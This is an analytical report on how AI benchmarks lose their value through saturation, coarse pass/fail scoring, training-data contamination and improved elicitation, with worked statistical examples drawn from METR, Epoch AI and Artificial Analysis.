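Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each selected benchmark.

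Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index rose from 0.51 in the younger group to 0.60 in the older group, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression with all the recorded properties, age and the number of items were most consistently associated with saturation, and citations added little once age was included.

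These results compare benchmarks of different ages at one point in time, rather than tracking each benchmark as it ages. The selection may also have weakened the trend. If developers drop a benchmark once it saturates, its leaderboard goes out of date, and the study would have excluded it. The remaining benchmarks older than five years are those that people still found worth running.

Some of the association with size would appear in any data set scored this way, because n is part of the index. If the benchmark with scores of 81% and 78% had 10,000 items instead of 500, S would be 0.76 instead of 0.94 without any change in the models. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because they measure small gaps more precisely.

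In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "myth busting" and state that they have no protective effect. This claim rests on a comparison of four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If the 29 saturated benchmarks were scattered at random among the 60, all four private ones would escape saturation about 6% of the time, so on a simple count even a perfect record for the private benchmarks would miss the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing the full index values could detect somewhat more, but four cases are still very few. The study supports the narrower claim that privacy does not guarantee a benchmark a long life. This is to be expected, because better models can still solve hidden questions that they have not memorised.

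The index also fails to capture the ceiling that the definition requires. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of the highest attainable score, so they used the best observed score, which puts the best model at the ceiling by construction on every benchmark and at every date. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, and they describe this as stagnation in the text but categorize it as "very high saturation". The score level affects the index only through the standard error, and in the wrong direction. A 1-point gap on 500 items gives S = 0.92 when the scores are near 99%, and more than 0.99 when they are near 50%, because scores in the middle of the scale are noisier. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both saturated and stagnated ones. Reporting the top score and an estimate of the attainable maximum next to the index would help considerably to distinguish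 the two.

### Pass/fail scoring as a cause

If the best models tie on tasks that could still separate them, the scoring rule may be at fault. Dong and colleagues argue that it often is on benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Most such benchmarks record only whether a run passed, which can hide differences between models in two ways.

One reason scores stop separating the best models is that a pass-or-fail result for each task is too coarse. Neighbouring entries among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are at most 1.4 points apart, while the statistical test that Dong and colleagues used reliably detects only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Errors in the benchmark's own checks are larger still. When another group strengthened those checks, 17.7% of the median entry's accepted solutions failed. The correction reversed the order of 8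 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already noise.

The other is that a pass doesn't show how well the model did the task. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the model's query takes, compares that time with a threshold, and then discards the measurement. A query that barely passes gets the same credit as one that runs ten times faster.

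Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let J be the measured quantity, such as a running time, J_base its value for a simple baseline and J_ref its value for a strong reference solution. A run that fails the basic validity check scores 0. For any other run, the score is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose that a query takes 80 seconds at first and an expert gets it down to 20. A model that reaches 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, one that reaches 10 seconds scores 1.5 and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. A pass/fail rule with the bar at the expert's time would give the last three the same result. The logarithm makes each halving of the time worth the same amount, and the maximum of 3 keeps one unusual task from dominating the average.

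They then re-scored existing runs under both rules. The table gives the number of tiers among the ten best models (seven for SWE-fficiency), and more tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | What models have to do | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation contests | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Speed up numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
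| SWE-fficiency | Speed up existing software | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

When ALE-Bench was scored pass/fail with the median human as the bar, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten became indistinguishable. Partial credit below the bar did not help, but credit above it restored the tiers. Raising the bar helped only in part. With the contest winner as the bar, the newer models formed two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A bar chosen to separate the older models put the newer top ten back into one tier. A pass/fail bar separates models only within one band of ability, whereas the graded score ranked both the older and the newer models.

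This is good evidence that pass/fail scoring can produce ties between models that differ. It is weaker evidence that much of the observed saturation arises this way, because ALE-Bench never officially used pass/fail scoring, and Dong and colleagues imposed it for the experiment. MLE-bench does use pass/fail scoring, but the graded score separated the models less well there because the wide spread of competition results added noise.

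They re-ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with four models, three times each, on 13 tasks whose tests compute a quantity, such as speedup. Three of the models tied on pass/fail scoring. On a portfolio-optimisation task, those three passed every run, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, however, the graded score separated only one of the tied pairs. When they excluded failed runs, it separated none.

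The remedy also works only for tasks that compare a quantity with a threshold. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 do so, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks. A repaired program, for example, usually either works or does not. For tasks without a threshold, Dong and colleagues recommend stricter checks, more tasks or attempts, and reporting tiers instead of ranks.

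### FrontierMath and the end of a format

When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Because the test was revised, the difference between the scores is not an exact measure of progress, but it does show how briefly a pass/fail test can be informative about the best models. Most of the problems could not separate models at launch because every model failed them, and almost none can now separate Astra from a better model.

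Four months earlier, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had argued that the classic format for reasoning benchmarks was no longer useful. These benchmarks use text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which take human experts at most several hours and which experts do better than models. The essay's representative example is GPQA. In earlier data from Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. With 198 items, the standard error of that gap is about 3.6 points, so even the first and fifth models did not differ significantly.

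A saturated benchmark shows only that its own items no longer separate the best models. The format itself is exhausted only if new, harder items in the same format also saturate. The essay's claim that this happens rests mostly on experience, but Tier 4 has since provided a striking example, because specialists wrote its problems to be out of reach.

Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one element of the recipe. Evaluators could add images, where models are weaker. In an informal test, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models got about 40% right. Evaluators could also set much longer tasks, such as a series of games in which a player has to improve. They could accept answers that only people can judge, such as the AI solutions that official judges of the 2025 International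 Mathematical Olympiad graded by the rules for human contestants. Or they could test for performance above human level, and the essay mentions ALE-Bench and AlgoTune as examples. Evaluators kept using the old recipe because these options take more time and money.

Unsolved problems are the clearest example of a test above human ability. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and a proof-checking language makes the grading exact. Such a set has no human ceiling, but it is still finite. It also has the weakness that Dong and colleagues found in very high bars, where all models that solve nothing get the same score of zero.

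### A ceiling that widens the error bars

In most benchmarks, saturation makes the scores bunch together. In the task suite of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it makes the uncertainty grow. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives models tasks ranging from seconds to many hours and fits a curve of success against length. With t for the time that a task takes a human and h for the model's horizon, the standard curve is

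p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time.

Locating the horizon h requires tasks that the model mostly fails. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with a horizon of 12 hours fits this result, and so does a flatter curve with a horizon of 66 hours. For 30-hour tasks, the first curve predicts 29% success and the second 54%. With only five tasks of that length, the expected number of successes is 1.4 or 2.7, so one lucky run is enough to make the two curves hard to tell apart.

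Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, and the longest tasks in the suite took humans about 30 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. The interval spans nearly four doublings, or about two years of progress at the rate Lee gives of one doubling every six or seven months. The suite could still show that the model handled tasks of several hours, but not how it compared with a somewhat stronger model.

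METR had enlarged the suite only weeks earlier. With the larger suite, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026), but for Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off for it. In the January suite, only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times.

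After Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved nearly everything in the suite in May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. That is correct, and users who need reliable systems would learn more from the stricter figure, but using it would delay saturation only for a limited time. If β is 1, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so closing the gap takes two doublings, or roughly a year at the same pace.

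In the full title of METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. One new task was to design evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for higher scores, but a person has to grade them.

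Estimated human times raise the ceiling but make the horizons less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so progress over time is easier to establish than the level of any one model.

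Even exactly measured time horizons are hard to compare across the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks became hardly any harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As METR adds longer tasks, someone has to recheck how human time relates to difficulty in the new range.

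### Tests that can no longer rule out a danger

An evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability reaches its effective ceiling at the threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. As long as models score below that threshold despite serious elicitation, the test supports the conclusion that they lack the capability. Once a model passes, the test no longer supports that conclusion, and stronger successors will usually pass too. The test then can't rule out the capability in frontier models, even if the threshold was 40% and most of the scale is still unused.

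A safety test can be useful even when it doesn't separate the best models. Suppose that the five best models all score zero on a test of help with biological weapons. The gap between the first and the fifth is zero, so Akhtar and colleagues' index is 1, its highest value. Yet the test is still doing what its users want, and anyone who dropped it because of the index would lose a working warning of dangerous models.

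GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill in computer attacks, according to OpenAI. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* adds that OpenAI treats the model as having "Critical" cyber capability under its safety rules and restricts requests that could lead to advanced attacks. Another 100% from a successor would not change that decision, and the test cannot measure how far beyond the threshold either model is. It is still useful for smaller models that might fail it.

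Once a model passes a capability threshold, evaluators need to know how much difference the ability makes rather than whether the model has it, and a fixed set of tasks is badly suited to measuring that. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, after a deep-access investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

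An investigation of this kind has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark does, but it is much harder for outsiders to repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

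## Contamination: when models have seen the questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The benchmark can therefore stop ranking models correctly even while scores are well below the maximum. Contamination is harder to prove than saturation because most of the evidence is in training data that developers do not publish.

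### What a model may have seen

The simplest case is verbatim exposure, where the training data contain a test item word for word. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a large instance in Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. The data for one stage of its training contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

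A model's training data may also contain a test problem in other words. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The Olmo 3 training data include a function that does this by a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a pair semantic duplicates, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample from the first and largest stage, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of items in a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

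Training on look-alike tasks is less direct. A developer might generate thousands of new logic puzzles in ZebraLogic's format, none with the same solution as a test item. The model then gets a lot of practice at that kind of puzzle without seeing any of the test questions.

A model with web access may also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They searched the agents' logs for links to sites that host benchmark questions, measured the overlap between each question and the retrieved text, and had a language model judge whether the text revealed the answer. On one benchmark, this judge caught 83% of the leaks that human annotators identified and produced no false positives.

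The agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set, MedQA.

The leaks are well documented, but their effect on scores is less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put it at up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which the search returned no suspicious links (20.8%). The 4% is a rough estimate because this comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without suspicious links, so the same calculation would imply that the leaks lowered its scores.

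### Contamination or legitimate learning

In this report, contamination means exposure to test questions during training that makes the score overstate the model's ability. Finding answers during the test is a fault in the protocol instead, because the evaluator can run the same questions again without web access, while it is hard to remove a question that a model has already learned. Finding answers is acceptable for some uses, such as when a doctor wants a tool for looking up medical facts.

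Look-alike tasks are the difficult case, because models also acquire real skills through practice. To test how far the benefit of such practice extends, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of 250 items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the other half as on the half used for training. On True Detective, a different set of mystery puzzles, accuracy barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

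The True Detective result is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% before the extra training, when random guessing gets about 24%. A test that is far too hard for a model may not show a moderate improvement. The gain did carry over with MBPP, where training on semantic duplicates of half the exercises raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points and on HumanEval by almost 12. That looks like ordinary learning, since both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises.

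It is reasonable to draw the line at whether a gain carries over to other tests of the same construct, but where that line falls depends on the claim. A high ZebraLogic score after heavy practice on similar puzzles is valid evidence that a model can solve such puzzles, but misleading as evidence of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may aim to cover every common task in training, in which case shallow generalisation would be good enough for most users. They accept this goal, but want people to acknowledge that benchmark scores would then no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems.

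Contamination also depends on both the model and the benchmark. Olmo 3's training data contaminated about half of ZebraLogic for that model, but the puzzles remain valid for any model whose developers kept them out of its training data. Newly written questions are valid for every model that finished training before their release. Calling a benchmark "contaminated" is therefore incomplete unless the claim names the models, although a single contaminated model near the top can make a ranking unreliable.

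### Looking for traces in the data and the model

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for long runs of words or characters that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have, and it misses paraphrased questions. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters to the semantic duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6% of the duplicates.

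A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. A model that reproduces the string has probably trained on the files. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method depends on the developers' cooperation. The string doesn't stop someone who wants to train on the test data, and searching for it won't find copies of the questions that leave it out.

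*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, includes the same string in its public repository and its private items. If a model reproduces the string, its developers may have trained it on the public repository. The string is evidence that the private items leaked only if the developers never had access to the repository, which is hard to prove because the repository is public. A separate string for the private items would make a leak easier to infer.

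Memory probes test what the model can recall. An evaluator can give it the first half of an item and ask for the rest, and OpenAI did something similar with SWE-bench Verified. A more rigorous version uses the order of the items. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) attributes it to Oren and colleagues. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, except by chance. A preference for the published order is therefore evidence that the model has seen the file, and the evaluator can calculate how likely that preference would be by chance. The test misses items that reached the model one at a time, in a different order or in paraphrase.

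Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method checks the probability the model assigns to the text, assuming that this is higher for text it was trained on. Researchers measure success with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods, which requires training many additional models for comparison. It worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

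Higher figures in the literature often have another explanation. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues on test collections in which the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones. A classifier could separate the two groups well without using the language model, because texts from different years differ in topic and style.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated several small open models and tried ten detection methods. Some methods detected the contamination at first, but the signals faded after further training on clean problems, while scores remained about 7 points too high on average. When the contamination came at the end of training, most methods did little better than guessing. A negative result from these methods is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model is clean.

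Reading a model's internal activations has not yet reliably detected contamination. Braun trained simple classifiers on these activations, controlling for differences between the two sets of texts. One audit seemed to find contamination (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in the controls. The method also failed to flag models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Braun leaves open whether models have any internal signal of familiarity that such a classifier could detect.

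### Comparing old questions with new ones

Evaluators can also look for the effect of exposure by comparing a model's scores on questions it may have seen with its scores on questions it cannot have seen. This requires neither the training data nor access to the model's internals.

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses publication dates to detect contamination. It collects dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and its first paper used 400 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. If a model does much better on problems published before its training cutoff than on later ones, a likely reason is that it saw the earlier problems in training. DeepSeek's models, for example, did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. But the later problems may also be harder or cover different topics. A drop that appears in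 one model and not in others is stronger evidence of contamination, because a change in difficulty should affect them all.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of dates with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school mathematics problems written to resemble GSM8K. According to Braun, the two sets match in the share of people who solve the problems, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, so GSM8K scores were inflated for some models but not others. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation between models.

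ConStat, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), turned the comparison into a general statistical test. It defines contamination by its effect, as artificially high performance that does not generalise. The evaluator picks a second benchmark and runs a group of reference models on both. Their results show how scores on the two benchmarks usually relate. If the suspect model scores higher on the original than expected from its score on the second, the excess is the estimated inflation. The test found substantial inflation in several popular open models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families.

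What the test can detect depends on the second benchmark. Reworded versions of the same items reveal memorised wording, and new items of the same kind reveal whether a model has learned particular questions and their answers. Only a different benchmark for the same ability can reveal practice on similar tasks. In the MuSR experiment, training on rewritten items raised accuracy by about 20 points on seen and unseen items alike, so a comparison like GSM1k's would have found no inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance.

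### Exposure and inflation are different quantities

Exposure means that test questions were in a model's training data, and inflation is the number of points this adds to its score. Exposure can occur without inflation. About half of ZebraLogic was in Olmo 3's training data, yet the model solved only 36.9% of the puzzles, though it might have solved fewer without the exposure. Braun cites earlier research by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test items without using them when answering.

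How a model is exposed to test questions also affects how much its score rises. Wang, Li and colleagues found that one model scored almost 9 points higher after training on test questions with worked answers than after clean training. When the questions appeared only in a short phase of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the difference was not significant.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce a realistic level of exposure. They estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples in Olmo 3's data were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four rewritten versions of every item in half of MuSR. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained on clean data got worse late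 in training.

The rate comes from elementary Python exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment duplicated 125 items at once, so they made up 5% of the training examples. The result shows what would happen if MuSR-like stories were as common in training data as basic programming exercises, so 10 points is not an estimate of the inflation in current MuSR scores.

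Contamination contributes to a benchmark's obsolescence only when it inflates scores. If every model had seen every question but no score had changed, the benchmark would rank the models as well as before. Evaluators can estimate inflation by comparing how the suspect model and an unexposed reference model score on the old questions and on a fresh set.

Suppose each set has 1,000 items. The suspect model scores 90% on the old set and 78% on the fresh one, and the reference model scores 60% and 58%. The suspect's drop is 12 points. The reference model cannot have lost anything through lack of exposure, so its drop of 2 points suggests that the fresh set is slightly harder. The estimate is

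inflation = (90 − 78) − (60 − 58) = 10 points

Each of the four scores has a sampling error, and together they give a standard error of

SE = √( (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 5 to 15 points. An item-by-item analysis would usually narrow it. With 100 items per set, the interval would run from about −7 to 27, and the evaluator could not even say that there was any inflation.

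Suppose an unexposed rival scores 85% on the old set. The suspect model leads it by 5 points, but without the inflation it would have scored about 80% and trailed by 5. The old set therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order. If both scores were inflated by 10 points, the order would be right, although both scores would overstate what the models can do. A buyer can still use the old set to check whether the suspect model is better than one that scores 60%, because even 15 points of inflation would explain only half of the 30-point gap.

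The calculation assumes that a harder set lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less plausible when the two sets differ a lot. Suppose the reference model had dropped from 60% to 50%. Under this assumption, the inflation would be only 2 points. But the reference model's odds of a right answer would have fallen from 1.5 to 1. If the suspect model's odds fell by the same factor, its 78% on the fresh set would correspond to about 84% on the old one, an inflation of about 6 points. ConStat avoids choosing between points and odds by using many reference models to learn how scores on the two sets relate. It still needs models that have not seen the questions, and those are often old or weak.

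### A major index moves to private questions

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single score for each model, called the Intelligence Index. When it announced version 4.2 in September 2026, the firm said it was adding private test sets to prevent gaming. In version 5, which followed on 27 October, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score, a majority for the first time, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

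The most visible change was that open-weights models, which anyone can download once their developers release them, fell further behind the leading model. The best of them trailed by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro but not yet released its weights. The best models with released weights had 32 points, fewer than Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

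The Chinese outlet IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), concluded that the new version had removed the score gains developers had made by optimising for public questions. If so, the gap should be widest on the private tests. According to the announcement, however, it is widest on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at a command line. Neither is private, since the five tests that Artificial Analysis describes as private or held out already account for the full 60%.

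The table shows the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on each of four tests, multiplied by that test's weight in the index.

| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
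| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests together make up a quarter of the index, as do the two private ones. The public pair contributes 6.9 points to the gap and the private pair 4.7. The two models score almost the same on the other five tests combined, which make up the remaining half. These figures explain the gap in version 5 but not its growth since version 4.3. Explaining the growth would require results for each test in both versions, but the available figures don't support the idea that private questions are the main reason for it.

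Other results are consistent with this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weights model, scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although it was 18 points ahead of DeepSeek's model on the whole index.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, comes closest to a direct check for contamination. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had been public and those that models had saturated, then added new ones. Scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. If the public questions had greatly inflated scores, the fall should have been larger, at least on this test.

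Several other changes could have widened the gap without any contamination. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests and added two, both made up of long, multi-step tasks. Scores in version 5 also depend more on how much computing effort a model uses on each task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest in version 4.3, and 20 points higher in version 5.

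Keeping only the hard questions widens the score gaps between models even when their answers stay the same. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index uses only 40 of them, leaving out those that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve the 30 easier problems, but one solves 28 of the other 40 and the other solves 20. Their scores differ by about 11 percentage points on all 70 problems and by 20 points on the hard subset.

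Not every change at the top came from the new version either. One day after the launch, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a new model that took first place on the same index with 59 points, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

### What private and renewed tests cost

A private test protects against the most direct kind of exposure, since developers cannot accidentally collect unpublished questions. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there to test it. A private test also doesn't prevent developers from training a model on similar tasks, which they can design from a description of the test or a few examples.

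Outsiders cannot check the questions in a private test. Researchers could find the errors in MMLU's answer key because anyone can read it. Users of a private test have to trust the operator's answer key, scoring and choice of tasks, and the operator may have commercial interests. FrontierCode 2.0, which has as much weight in the index as any other test, belongs to Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Private questions also make research on contamination harder to check. Braun was not allowed to redistribute the GSM1k problems, so readers cannot use them to repeat the analysis.

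Publishing a matched sample restores some of this scrutiny. Artificial Analysis has released a public subset of AA-Omniscience, which it calibrated so that models score similarly on the public and private questions. Outsiders can check the sample for mistakes. It could also serve as the "old set" in the inflation calculation. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, and earlier models do not, exposure is the likely cause.

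Regularly renewed tests such as LiveCodeBench publish their questions and rely on new ones to avoid contamination. But a question is certain to be uncontaminated only for models whose training data end before it was published. Suppose a benchmark adds 30 problems a month and the newest model's training data end two months before the test. Only 60 problems are then safe for comparing that model with others, and a score of 50% on them has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

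Renewing a benchmark also makes it harder to compare results over time. In a public gallery of language models, Raschka (2026) separates scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, and lists a model without a version 5 score as "N/A" even if it had an earlier one. Older models drop out of the comparison unless someone pays to run them on the new version.

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 to place models from different years on one continuous scale. Such a scale can connect old and new tests only through models that have taken both, so it depends on the old results being sound. But it lets people express the gap between models in time instead of points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka measured how long open-weights models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3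 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

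## Better elicitation: when a new way of running the model overturns old results

A better way of running a model can overturn an evaluation result even when the questions are sound and no model has seen them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, but OpenAI reported 99.9% with a different setup.

Better elicitation can overturn the claim that a model cannot do a task, because that claim covers every way of running the model, including those nobody has tried, and a single success refutes it. It cannot overturn a report that the model did the task, which describes something that already happened. Contamination or a faulty scoring rule can still undermine a reported success, and the success may be partly due to the scaffold, but these problems don't come from better elicitation.

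Better elicitation is therefore much more likely to overturn low scores than high ones. It can also overturn rankings, because a new method may help the losing model more than the winner. Evaluations meant to rule out a dangerous capability are the most vulnerable, because they depend entirely on the model's failures.

### Stale results, obsolete protocols and obsolete items

When a new elicitation method overturns an old finding, the remedy depends on whether the result, the protocol or the test items are out of date. The result is stale if rerunning the evaluation under the same rules would give a useful answer. The protocol is obsolete if getting a useful answer would require new rules but not new items. The items are obsolete if even new rules would not produce a useful answer.

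Epoch AI replaced an obsolete protocol in February 2026. It overhauled the scaffold, computing environments and token limits, then reran key models, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores rose significantly on the same items. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out results from before the change.

An evaluator can work through the three possibilities in order of effort, by re-running the current protocol, then trying a better one, and writing new items only if both fail. But re-running is not always possible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new task suite and new evaluation software, but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, so their old results could not be updated, and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

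### Measuring what a protocol leaves out

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under the best protocol known and its score under the standard one:

elicitation gap = s_best − s_standard

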